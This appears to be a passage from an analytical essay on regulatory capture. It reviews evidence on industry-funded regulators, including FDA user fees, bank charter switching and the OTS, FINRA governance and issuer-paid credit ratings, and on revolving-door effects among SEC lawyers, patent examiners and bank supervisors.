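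### Lives gained and lost

Faster approval gets good drugs to patients sooner, but it may also let more unsafe drugs through. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to measure both effects in the same unit. They estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market because of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act and used sales data to value the earlier access. They put the combined gain to companies and consumers at $14–31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each.

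The estimate of harm covers drugs that companies submitted during the act's first ten years and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, these drugs caused the loss of no more than 56,000 life-years. By this estimate, the benefits were 2.5 to 5.5 times the greatest possible harm.

The estimate of benefits depends on the assumption that sales show how much good a drug does, which is doubtful when patients and doctors know little about a new product. The upper limit on harm covers only drugs that left the market. If a faster review missed a side effect and the drug stayed on sale with a new warning, the calculation omits the patients it hurt. The result gives some support to the view that the act did more good than harm, but "greatest possible harm" is too strong a term for the harm it counts.

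In *The Risk We Bear*, Olson (2008) compared how many suspected serious side effects doctors, patients and companies reported to the FDA for drugs with faster and slower reviews. Drugs with faster reviews had more reports, including reports of reactions that put people in hospital or killed them. Olson adjusted for several differences between the drugs, including how widely doctors prescribed them and how novel they were. It is hard to adjust for everything, because the FDA reviews drugs for gravely ill people faster and those patients have more bad outcomes whatever they take. Reporting is also patchy, and a new drug in the news may attract more reports than an old one.

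Studies of withdrawals are more reassuring. GAO calculated that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.10 per cent of the new drugs approved in 1985–1992 and 3.47 per cent of those approved in 1993–2000. Berndt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference either. But each of GAO's percentages represents fewer than ten drugs, so the comparison could easily miss a real increase of 50 per cent or more in the withdrawal rate.

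Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues (2014) also counted boxed warnings, the strongest warnings the FDA puts on a drug's label. In *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals*, they followed 748 new drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. The estimated chance that a drug would get a new boxed warning or leave the market within sixteen years was 21.2 per cent before the act and 26.7 per cent after it. Either the later drugs were more dangerous or the FDA had become better at finding danger and quicker to warn about it, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't show which.

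### Approvals just before the deadline

Some of the strongest evidence of harm comes from the timing of approvals. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals began to bunch in the weeks before review deadlines after the act took effect. It then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

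Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning. Companies were also more likely to stop selling at least one form of such a drug, such as a particular tablet or injection. The withdrawal estimate was very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

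Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple of the FDA disputed the result in a letter to the journal. They wrote that the data contained errors and that the differences were not statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and found weaker associations, but maintained that drugs approved just before deadlines still had more problems. The original odds ratios, which people still quote, are therefore too high to rely on.

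In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found approvals bunching before deadlines, and more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among the drugs approved then. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, panels of outside experts the agency consults about difficult applications, suggested that deadlines were cutting short the discussion at the end of a review.

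A separate team, Downing, Shah and colleagues, found something similar in later data on 222 new drugs (*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, 2017). Drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, after adjustment for other differences. Yet drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem.

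Another possible explanation is that easy cases finish early and hard ones take all the time available. A drug with worrying trial results would then be more likely both to reach its deadline and to cause problems later, even if nobody rushed. The low rate of problems among the fastest reviews fits this explanation well, but the advisory committee evidence fits rushing better. Most likely both are true to some extent, and we can't tell from the studies how much of the extra risk would disappear if reviewers had another month.

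If rushed reviewers are missing faults, more staff or more flexible deadlines would help, but replacing the fees with taxes would not if Congress kept the same deadlines.

### Money, deadlines and a seat at the negotiation

Three parts of the user fee act could affect safety, and any one of them could exist without the others, though people who argue about the act often treat it as a single cause. The fees pay for more reviewers and make the FDA dependent on companies. The deadlines limit how long those reviewers can take. The negotiation lets the industry influence the deadlines, the FDA's priorities and how it spends the fees.

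The studies provide the most evidence about deadlines. The FDA reviewed almost every drug in Downing and colleagues' sample when companies were already paying fees and helping to negotiate the rules. The fees and negotiations therefore can't easily explain why drugs approved near a deadline did worse than others from the same years. The studies were not designed to test whether industry money corrupts the FDA, though people sometimes cite them as proof that it does.

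Philipson and colleagues and Frank and colleagues compared outcomes with and without the act as a whole, so they can't separate the effects of its parts. Olson's main result concerns review speed, which both extra staff and deadlines affect. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the money, but they measured review speed, not whether reviewers became more lenient.

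Leniency in return for money would be hard to detect. Each application costs the same, so researchers can't check whether companies that paid more were treated more leniently. Orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, go through the same process without an application fee, but they make a poor comparison. The same reviewers assess them, on salaries that come largely from the same pool of fees, and their trials tend to be smaller and their patients sicker. Large companies pay more in annual charges, but they also have more experience of preparing applications, so they might get easier reviews without any leniency.

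The effect of letting companies negotiate is the hardest to measure, because they have taken part in every renewal. *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach, 2022) reviewed the legislation and found that renewals had brought many changes the industry favoured, including changes to the evidence that companies must provide. This fits the idea that companies use the renewals to get easier rules, but patients' groups also wanted some of these changes, and Congress might have made them without the fees. Carpenter and Moss's standard would still require evidence that the industry moved policy away from the public interest.

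Under the next agreement, the FDA would be able to postpone its decision on a new drug once, by three months, if inspectors find problems at a factory. This would loosen some deadlines without changing the fees or the negotiations. Researchers might then be able to check whether drugs that got extra time turned out to be safer than similar drugs that didn't, although factory problems are only one reason a review might need longer.

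### Agencies that rely on fees more heavily

Several regulators outside the United States depend on company money even more than the FDA does. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new drugs for the European Union, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) for Britain, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) for Australia. The budget shares below come from Demasi (2022).

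| Agency | Share paid by industry | Who sets the fees | Standard time limit for a new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 65% (human drugs) | Congress, after talks between the FDA and industry | 10 months after a 60-day check |
| EMA | 89% | EU legislators | 210 days, with pauses while the company answers questions |
| MHRA | 86% | Ministers, by regulation | 210 days, with similar pauses |
| TGA | 96% | The government, by regulation | 255 working days |

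The other three agencies consult companies about fees, but none has an equivalent of the American negotiation, in which the programme expires unless Congress passes a new law. Companies in Europe therefore seem to have less bargaining power, even though regulators there depend more on industry money. Much of the EMA's fee income goes to national regulators, whose scientists carry out most of the assessments. For drugs that don't go through the EMA, a company that wants to sell in several countries can choose which national agency leads the review, which gives agencies that need the income a reason to make themselves attractive to companies.

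Australia ties fees to deadlines more directly than the United States does. If the TGA takes more than 255 working days to evaluate a new drug, it loses a quarter of its evaluation fee. When an FDA reviewer misses a deadline, the agency keeps the fee, though the delay may hurt its record before the next renewal. Because the Australian penalty is much more immediate, it would be useful to know whether approvals there also bunch before the deadline and whether those drugs cause more problems.

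Income from fees can be fragile. Britain's MHRA earned money by assessing drugs for the EMA until Britain left the European Union. After losing this work, it planned to cut about a fifth of its staff. Companies weren't punishing the agency, but a regulator with more tax funding would have lost a smaller share of its income.

Greater reliance on fees doesn't seem to make an agency faster. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Aminawung and colleagues, 2012) compared approvals from 2001 to 2010 and found that the median review took 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the EMA and 393 at Health Canada. The EMA gets the largest share of its budget from industry and Health Canada the smallest, about half, but both were slower than the FDA. Three agencies are too few to show much about the effect of fees, but the comparison does suggest that staff numbers and deadlines matter more.

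In a more critical investigation for *The BMJ*, Demasi argued that dependence on fees and the movement of reviewers to drug companies had compromised regulators' independence. She noted that the TGA approved more than nine in ten company applications in 2020–2021. The TGA firmly denied that its funding was a conflict of interest. Regulators generally defend the fees by saying that the law fixes them in advance and that a company pays for an assessment, not an approval. This is a good answer to the charge that companies buy particular decisions, but a less convincing one to the worry that an agency may come to treat the companies as its customers.

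Companies seldom apply if they expect a refusal and often withdraw when they see one coming, so a high approval rate doesn't settle whether fees influence an agency's decisions. Demasi's findings about data are more informative. The FDA and its Japanese counterpart, which gets 85 per cent of its budget from industry, routinely obtained the trial data for each patient, so their staff could redo a company's analysis. The EMA, the MHRA and the TGA generally relied on the companies' own summaries and analyses. Japan's example suggests that an agency can get most of its budget from fees and still check the raw data, if it insists on receiving the data and has the staff to check them.

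## Finance: levies, and regulators that firms can choose

American banks can choose between supervisors, unlike drug companies, which need FDA approval to sell in the United States. Every bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, from either the federal government or a state. The charter determines who examines the bank and who collects its fees. A bank that dislikes its supervisor can apply for a different charter and pay its fees to another regulator instead. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) mentions that JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national charter to a state one and later back.

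The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. A state bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

The OCC gets almost all its funding from assessments, which are levies that rise with a bank's assets, though the rate per dollar falls as the bank grows. Most state departments charge their banks too. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't bill state banks for routine examinations, because the Federal Reserve earns income from its securities and the FDIC collects insurance premiums from both state and national banks. Partly for this reason, supervision is usually cheaper under a state charter, and small banks tend to prefer one.

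Firms that must pay a levy whatever the regulator decides have little to bargain with, but a bank that can switch regulators by changing its charter pays almost voluntarily. Suppose a regulator spends all its income on 1,000 staff, and one bank provides 13 per cent of that income but needs only 50 examiners. If the bank leaves, the regulator loses the money for 130 people and saves the cost of 50, so 80 people who work on other banks lose their jobs. If the bank's fee had covered only the cost of examining it, those 80 people would have kept their jobs.

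The regulator also loses its authority over the bank. An official who thinks the next supervisor would be more lenient might decide in good faith that going easy on the bank is better than losing it.

Defenders of letting banks choose their regulator argue that competition makes regulators drop unnecessary rules and protects banks from a tyrannical or politically driven supervisor. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, worried about a competition in laxity. Henderson and Tung (2012), in *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, conclude that the choice banks had before the 2008 financial crisis was "a race to the bottom", and propose an auction to decide which regulator supervises each bank.

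### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The usual example of such a race is the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that chartered and supervised thrifts (savings banks that specialise in home loans). Like the OCC, it was funded by assessments, but it had fewer large institutions to charge. The biggest was Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift that made many risky mortgages. According to a 2010 review by the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC, Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue between 2003 and 2008.

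Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, moved its bank from the OCC to the OTS in March 2007. The Washington Post reported the following year that, according to Countrywide executives, the OTS had presented itself as a less antagonistic regulator. The OTS gained a large new payer only briefly. Countrywide got into trouble within months, and Bank of America bought it in 2008.

Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. JPMorgan Chase took over its assets. Agarwal and colleagues write that without that deal, the failure would have used up the entire federal deposit insurance fund.

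A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, but that their superiors had mostly relied on the bank's promises to fix them. The agency kept the bank's overall rating at 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 until early 2008. It also obstructed the FDIC, which would bear the losses if the bank failed, by limiting its examiners' access to the bank's records and barring them from examinations. In an email, the agency's director called Washington Mutual's chief executive "my largest constituent".

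In terms of the earlier calculation, the chance of detection was high but the chance of action was low. The examiners' findings were also harsher than the agency's response, which suggests the agency was more unwilling to act than unaware of the problems.

It is harder to say how much of the unwillingness came from the fees. The OTS had long favoured light regulation. In 2003 its director posed for photographers with a chainsaw over a stack of banking rules, next to bank lobbyists and an FDIC official, John Reich, who held garden shears. Reich later ran the OTS and wrote the "constituent" email. Regulators that didn't depend on any one bank's fees also did badly before the crisis. The fees gave the OTS a motive, but Carpenter and Moss would point out that this doesn't prove the fees caused its decisions.

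Congress abolished the OTS through the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, and the OCC took over most of its thrifts in 2011. The act also made it much harder for a bank to change its charter while under a serious enforcement order. This restricts the most dangerous kind of switch, in which a bank leaves because its supervisor has started to act. But the OCC is still funded by assessments, and a healthy bank can still choose between a national and a state charter.

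### Do higher fees buy leniency?

Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, found that banks that paid more in fees got more lenient supervision and took more risk. One agency's collapse can't settle whether fees make supervisors lenient, and neither can a simple comparison of banks that pay a lot with banks that pay little, because large banks differ from small ones in many other ways. They therefore used the regulators' fee schedules, which divide assets into brackets with a different rate for each, like income tax. Because fees don't rise evenly with size, the schedules help to separate the effect of the fee from that of size.

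Their result is the closest thing in this literature to direct evidence that a regulator is more lenient with those who pay it more. It comes from a working paper, however. It also compares banks that pay different amounts under a fee schedule, so it doesn't show how far an agency would go to keep a payer as important as Washington Mutual.

### Two examiners for the same bank

Agarwal and colleagues studied whether two regulators treat the same bank differently under identical rules. Researchers can't answer this by comparing the banks of strict and lenient regulators, since a risky bank may have sought out a lenient one. But the Riegle Act of 1994 led state and federal examiners to take turns at many state banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's condition, so over many banks and years, the banks should be in similar condition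 on average whichever side examines them.

Each examination ends with a rating from 1 to 5, known as CAMELS after its components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The rating affects what a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge or open branches. The study followed ratings from 1996 to 2010. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination could be in the rotation, so the study covers mostly healthy banks, and most of them are small.

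Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners at the same banks. State examiners raised them more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The difference was largest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits under federal supervision, probably because the examiners forced them to admit problems and deal with them. Some banks began tidying up their accounts before a federal examination. This should have made federal ratings more favorable, so the true gap may be wider than the measured one.

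*Sumit Agarwal*, a press article about the research, reports that the Federal Reserve made 76 per cent of the downgrades at banks where it shared supervision with a state. The FDIC made 65 per cent of the downgrades at banks where it did the same.

Agarwal and colleagues found it unlikely that state and federal examiners complement each other, with the state doing a quick review and the federal examiners a thorough one. If they did, state examiners would have little reason to reverse federal downgrades, and the gap between their ratings wouldn't have widened, as it did, when the local economy was doing badly.

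The leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to the federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks couldn't repay the government's bailout money. A bank with a wide gap between its state and federal ratings was also more likely to fail later. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the one based on rotation, because lenient states may differ from strict ones in other ways. Banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were also related to how lenient it was, as one would expect if banks look for lenient supervisors.

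Local unemployment best explained the leniency. State officials apparently didn't want to crack down on banks that lent to struggling local businesses. They also had less money and fewer trained staff. The study found no support for the hypothesis that corruption, including officials' hopes of getting jobs in banking, explained the leniency.

Agarwal and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in an earlier draft, in 2012, where they wrote that regulatory capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. State regulators objected to some of the data, and to the fact that two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks, whose examiners the study portrayed favorably. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state supervisors' association, also sent the researchers comments (CSBS, 2012), and they thank it for its feedback in the later draft.

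"Capture" is a rather poor term for this. An official who spares a local bank to protect jobs may be wrong about the public interest, but isn't necessarily acting on the bank's behalf.

The rotation can't isolate the effect of fees. State departments generally charged the banks they examined and their federal partners didn't, so the gap in ratings is in the direction one would expect if fees bought leniency. But state officials were also closer to the local economy and had fewer resources, and both would push the ratings in the same direction. The study's best evidence is about those two explanations. The lack of resources is an argument for giving regulators more money, even from the industry if there is no other source.

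### A levy without an exit

British banks also pay for their own supervision, but Britain offers them no choice of regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks, insurers and the largest investment firms are financially sound. Each raises its money through compulsory levies on the firms it oversees, and a large bank pays both. The FCA groups firms by type of business and charges each firm according to a measure of its size.

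The two regulators also keep only enough from fines to cover their enforcement costs and pass the rest to the Treasury, so they can't fund their other work by punishing firms.

A bank that is angry with the PRA therefore can't cut the PRA's budget by leaving for a rival, as Washington Mutual might have done to the OTS. But a levy that banks can't escape by switching regulators doesn't guarantee strict supervision. The FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), was funded the same way and still failed to prevent the collapse of Northern Rock in 2007 or the near-collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland a year later. In its report on the Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA admitted that it had assigned too few people to the bank and described sustained political pressure for a "light touch".

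International banks can also threaten to move business to New York, Dublin or Frankfurt. This would barely affect the regulators' finances, but ministers worry about jobs and tax. Since 2023 the law has required both regulators to support Britain's international competitiveness and growth as a secondary objective. American banks could put pressure on the OTS through its budget, whereas much of this kind of pressure on British regulators comes through Parliament, where voters can at least see it.

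### FINRA

Some proposals for AI oversight use FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation, as a model. FINRA charges its members according to their revenue, how many people they register and how much they trade. Almost any firm that sells securities to the American public has to join, so in this respect FINRA is more like the British regulators than like the OTS.

FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them and their employees. It also registers brokers, watches trading for signs of fraud, and runs the arbitration system in which customers bring claims against their brokers. A regulator that kept its fines could be tempted to fine too much, but FINRA holds the money from fines separately from its operating budget and restricts its use (FINRA 2026).

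The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. In June 2026, FINRA's board approved a proposal to let firms keep inspecting their own branch offices remotely, as they already could under a pilot scheme (FINRA, 2026). FINRA must then file the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether to approve it. The SEC also inspects FINRA, can change its rules, and hears appeals from firms and brokers that FINRA has punished. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

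The board's make-up goes back to a scandal. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense.

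In August 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to enforce its rules properly and that the dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. To settle the case, the NASD accepted fourteen undertakings. One required it to give the public and others from outside the industry substantial representation on its governing bodies, and another protected an independent internal audit office. The NASD later sold Nasdaq. In July 2007 it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms, and the SEC approved a new board for the combined body, FINRA (SEC, 2009).

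This case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The SEC identified the firms that had the influence, the rules that went unenforced and the investors who were harmed as a result.

FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) sets out the current board:

| Seats | Number | How they are filled |
|---|---|---|
| Public governors | 11 to 14 | The board appoints them |
| Industry: large firms | 3 | Large firms elect them |
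| Industry: mid-size firms | 1 | Mid-size firms elect them |
| Industry: small firms | 3 | Small firms elect them |
| Industry: other | 3 | The board appoints them |
| Chief executive | 1 | Reserved for the holder of the post |

The public governors always outnumber the ten from industry, but they hold only half the seats on a board of 22, the size FINRA reported in 2025. A committee of the board recommends the candidates for the public seats, so industry governors have a say in who represents the public. Large firms also have more elected seats per firm than small ones. Each group has three, but in April 2026 there were 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones. The board's chair since 2025, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large member firm.

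Critics disagree about whom FINRA answers to. In *FINRA Governance Review*, written for a group of lawyers who represent investors, Stoltmann and Edwards argue that the industry still substantially controls FINRA despite the public governors on its board. In *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, Peirce considers it a mistake to call FINRA self-regulation, since it is a private body that uses the government's power over its members. Both views could be right about different decisions, and large brokerage firms may have considerable influence over FINRA while small ones have little.

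The investors' lawyers have recently become more worried. According to PIABA's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*, their representative testified at a hearing in the House of Representatives that FINRA had lately given in to brokerage firms more than at any time in about three decades. She was referring to FINRA's programme to revise its rules, which FINRA says will remove unnecessary burdens and keep investors well protected. She thought FINRA was trying to protect itself from lawsuits and from a conservative plan to abolish it and hand its work to the SEC, an explanation unrelated to fees. Firms can't individually leave a compulsory regulator, but they can sue it or support politicians who want to abolish it.

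### Ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies offer a cleaner test of what happens when the payer changes. They are private companies, mainly Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, that judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Regulators have used their ratings to decide how much capital banks must hold and which bonds some funds may buy, though the agencies aren't regulators themselves. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issue the bonds, and an issuer can usually choose which agency to hire.

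Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

The rise in S&P's ratings came in bonds that promised larger fees, where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or that had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. S&P may have been too harsh before, which would make the higher ratings more accurate, but general harshness wouldn't explain this pattern very well.

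The size of the customer seems to matter too. In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) found that agencies rated securities backed by pools of mortgages and other loans more favorably when the issuer brought them more business. This is what one would expect if payers get leniency in return for money.

More competition between rating agencies doesn't clearly help when the issuer chooses the agency. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, ratings from S&P and Moody's rose and became worse at predicting default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the data and attributed the link to differences between industries, not to competition from Fitch. Competition from an agency that investors pay may have a better effect. Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after one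 such agency, Egan-Jones, began to rate it too.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a credit rating agency to each new security built from pooled loans. Issuers would still have paid for the first rating, but they could no longer have chosen the agency. The final law only told the SEC to study the problem and set up such a system if it saw fit, and the SEC never set one up.

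## Secondments and the movement of staff

A person's judgment can also depend on where they hope to work next. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) describes two studies of credit rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, the analysts had given those companies slightly higher ratings, but one study also found that they were more accurate overall. Regulatory staff who come from the industry, or hope to join it, may likewise do work that is both more skilled and more biased.

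Some people move between regulators and firms on secondment, and others through the revolving door, leaving a job at one for a job at the other. A regulator can also station its own examiners inside a firm, where they see the firm's staff every day but stay on the regulator's payroll.

| Form | Who pays | Who supervises | What usually happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm lends an employee to the regulator | The firm, the regulator or both | The regulator | The employee returns to the firm |
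| Regulator lends an employee to a firm | The regulator, the firm or both | The firm | The employee returns to the regulator |
| Official takes an industry job | The firm | The firm | The former official may deal with old colleagues on the firm's behalf |
| Industry employee joins the regulator | The regulator | The regulator | The new official stays, or later goes back to industry |
| Regulator stations an examiner inside a firm | The regulator | The regulator | The examiner moves to another firm or post |

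When a firm lends an engineer to a regulator and keeps paying the salary, it is making the regulator a gift. The regulator can remove the gift by reimbursing the firm, but the engineer still depends on the firm for their next promotion. Staff whom a regulator lends to a firm can learn how the business works and bring that knowledge back, although the firm chooses much of what they see.

### Reasons to be lenient or strict

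An official who wants an industry job could go easy on the firms that might offer one, or impress them by being tough. Which works better depends on why firms hire former officials. A firm that wants influence at the agency will probably prefer a friendly official, while a firm that wants someone who understands the rules may prefer one who has enforced them strictly. Economists call the first idea the rent-seeking or quid-pro-quo hypothesis and the second the human-capital hypothesis.

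Strict regulation by officials who later join industry doesn't necessarily serve the public. Officials may favour complicated rules because firms will later pay more for people who understand them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) call this "regulatory schooling" in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. Zheng's *The revolving door* proposes a similar theory, in which officials expand the market for their own expertise. So even if a study finds that officials who leave for industry were strict rather than lenient, their rules may still have been more burdensome than the public needed.

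People who come to a regulator from the industry may favour their old colleagues or see risks as those colleagues do. They may also know where firms hide their problems, which is the main reason for hiring them.

### Lawyers who were tougher before they left

The best evidence for the human-capital hypothesis comes from lawyers at the SEC. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data collection, 58 per cent of them still worked for the SEC, 31 per cent had left for private law firms, and the rest had gone elsewhere. Because 93 per cent of the cases ended in a settlement, wins and losses were a poor measure of how hard a lawyer had tried, so the study used the size of the damages, whether the case also led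 to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms obtained more money than the others. Their cases were no more or less likely to involve criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The toughest lawyers were those who left for firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for the number of such cases obtained 28 per cent more in damages than those who joined a typical firm, and their cases were about 7 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive.

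Perhaps the best lawyers win more and also get better offers. deHaan and colleagues reply that able lawyers who left for other kinds of firm should then have been tougher too, and they weren't. But specialist firms may be better at spotting good SEC lawyers. Which explanation is right matters little to the public, since under either one the lawyers who left hadn't been soft on the companies they prosecuted.

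The exceptions were among lawyers who joined specialist firms. Their enforcement was weaker on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if the new firm already employed many former SEC staff. In both situations, contacts might be worth more than expertise.

The researchers acknowledge a large gap in the study. The SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated but never charged, and a lawyer who wanted to do a future employer's client a favour might find it easiest to let the case drop before anyone outside the agency heard of it. The researchers tried to get round this by looking at cases that had attracted heavy press coverage, in which dropping the charges would have been difficult. Lawyers doing favours in these cases might have chosen milder charges instead, but the researchers found no sign of this.

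### Examiners who were kinder to future employers

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office provide the clearest evidence of leniency. They decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Most inventors apply through a law firm, and these firms like to hire former examiners. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can start at a law firm on as much as $160,000. Every letter about an application names the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

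Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, the firms that filed them and the examiners' later employers. Examiners who later joined a law firm had granted it 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents. The estimate accounts for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms filing stronger applications. The patent office also assigns applications roughly at random among the examiners in each specialised unit, so examiners couldn't easily pick out the strong ones from a firm they liked.

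An examiner seldom knows years ahead which firm will have a vacancy, so one who wanted a job might be lenient towards several. The researchers therefore looked at other firms in the same postcode area as the eventual employer, and found that examiners had granted them 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents. They also found that examiners who later left had been more lenient towards firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. The leniency towards future employers was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

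The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of quality. This would be expected if examiners were letting weaker applications through, and it weighs against the alternative explanation that they join firms whose applications they have come to admire.

Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that this could happen without an explicit deal, because a tacit understanding would produce the same pattern in the data. They do not conclude that examiners should have to wait before taking such jobs. A waiting period might deter talented recruits, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

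Drug reviewers at the FDA also move to the industry, but much less is known about whether this affects their decisions. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* describes a study in which two doctors, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, followed 55 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies, or about 27 per cent of all 55. Prasad thought the prospect of such a job might make reviewers want "to be agreeable, to get along", according to The Scientist's *Q&A*, though the study found no impropriety. The study didn't compare how reviewers treated the companies they later joined with how they treated others, so it shows that a motive for leniency is common but not that anyone acted on it.

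### What happens across whole agencies

Lucca and colleagues studied the movement of bank supervisors on a much larger scale, using 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for a federal or state banking regulator. They compared these people's moves with the number of severe enforcement orders, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice, that each agency had issued in each state and year.

Lucca and colleagues found that slightly more officials left banking regulators for the private sector when enforcement was strict, and many more people joined the regulators. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer officials should have left in those periods. Lucca and colleagues think the pattern better fits regulatory schooling, in which people join a regulator to learn new rules and then sell that knowledge. But a bank that has just received an enforcement order needs help with it regardless of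 who wrote it, and it could still hire the regulator's most lenient official. Total flows can't show which officials got the jobs, and Lucca and colleagues call the evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent".

Their figures on how long people stay may matter more for regulatory capacity. They estimate that about 88 per cent of those who started at a banking regulator in 1988 stayed three years or more, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. The median stay was six years, and people with postgraduate degrees left about two years earlier than others. Officials also left in greater numbers when the economy was doing well, which is when banks may be taking the risks that cause the next crisis.

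Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that the number of top executives with regulatory experience per American financial firm rose by 24 per cent between 2001 and 2015. They also found that when a firm announced such an appointment, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to the rest of the industry. Investors evidently expected the firms to benefit from these appointments.

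In the quarter after appointing a former regulator as an executive, the firms became less risky and did more to manage their risks, especially when the recruit came from an agency that supervises banks' financial soundness. Investors might have been expecting favours from the recruit's old agency, but this looks more like a firm buying expertise than protection. The recruit may not have caused the change, since a firm that had already decided to become more careful might also choose that moment to hire a former supervisor. These results concern what people did after they left their agencies and provide little evidence of how they treated firms while in office.

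### People who come from the industry

There is less research on moves into regulators than on moves out of them. deHaan and colleagues had information on earlier careers for a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairings. They found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms and the rest.

McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* found that SEC accountants who used to work for Deloitte or another big auditing firm are less likely to detect errors in a company's accounts if their former firm audited them. They have nothing to gain from missing the errors, so the bias looks like cultural capture, or perhaps trust in the methods they were trained in. It fades the longer they work at the SEC.

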